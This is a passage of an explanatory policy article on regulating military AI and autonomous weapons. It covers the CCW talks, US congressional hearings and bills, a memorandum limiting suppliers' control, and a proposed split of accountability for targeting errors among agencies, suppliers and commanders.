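The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president said the instrument could mix binding and non-binding parts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de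 ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that the convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former officers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Such talks could produce a treaty sooner, but the countries that opposed the plan might not sign it.

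For now the outcome adds no restrictions, and existing humanitarian law continues to apply. Even a binding treaty might not cover decision-support systems. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. Under that definition, the treaty would probably not cover software that recommends a target if a person approved the strike, even if the approval took only five seconds.

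A congressional hearing on 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), examined decision-support systems alongside autonomous targeting tools. The witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The Minab strike and the experiments on automation bias give that view some support. But nobody from the Pentagon or its suppliers was on the witness list, so the commission couldn't test their account of how reviews work.

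Some lawmakers want firmer rules. A bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June would require a designated human commander to keep ultimate authority over any use of force that involves AI-equipped autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that the bill would also require records of how people made decisions and selected targets. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation. Depending on how Congress defined "authorisation", Slotkin's bill could rule out the ship's automatic defence against a missile when only six seconds remain to fire, or allow a commander to authorise a set of limits in advance.

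### Who answers for an error

Hegseth told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions", but people in several organisations may have shaped a single strike. An intelligence agency owns the data, a company supplies the software, and an officer in a third organisation approves the action. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, but places no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

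The June memorandum doesn't fill the gap. It holds commanders at every level accountable for obligations about privacy and civil liberties, but these don't cover choosing a wrong target. It also weakens suppliers' control over their products. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts must bar suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that the memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

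A company that can't restrict how the military uses its software shouldn't be held responsible for a commander's choice to use it badly. It should still be responsible for whether the software does what the contract promises, and for faults it knew about and didn't disclose.

One commander should answer for the outcome of each action, since sharing that responsibility among five people can easily leave nobody accountable. The others involved should answer for their own part.

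| Who | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| The agency that owns the data | The age and source of each record, and any unanswered dispute about it |
| The supplier | Performance as promised, and known faults |
| The office that accepted the software | Tests under realistic conditions, including false data |
| The commander who set the tempo and limits | Whether people had the time, staff and sources to check |
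| The person who approved the action | Whether they made the required checks and acted on what they found |

Suppose an officer has 90 seconds to approve a strike, makes every check that time allows, and misses an error that takes nine minutes to find. Blaming the officer would be unfair and wouldn't prevent the next error, because the commander who set the tempo had made the necessary check impossible. If the officer had nine minutes and read only the summary, the officer should answer for that. Kahn expects militaries to write rules for such cases, as they already have for ships that run aground.

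Every required check also needs one person responsible for it, named in both the contract and the unit's orders, so that staff and supplier don't each leave it to the other, as may have happened with Maven. The unit should assume that any check without a named person is not being done.

Families of people killed by mistake shouldn't have to work out which office was at fault. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it can settle the blame among its own agencies and contractors afterwards.

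Investigators can assign responsibility this way only if the records survive. Marijan wants operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that outsiders can review. The Pentagon's new software rules require a record of the models, versions and significant datasets that teams use to generate or test software. Keeping the same record for each targeting recommendation would let investigators see what information the system had at the time. A unit can test its records in an exercise by planting a false entry and letting it reach approval. Someone from outside the unit then has to work out, from the logs alone, where the error entered and who could have stopped it.
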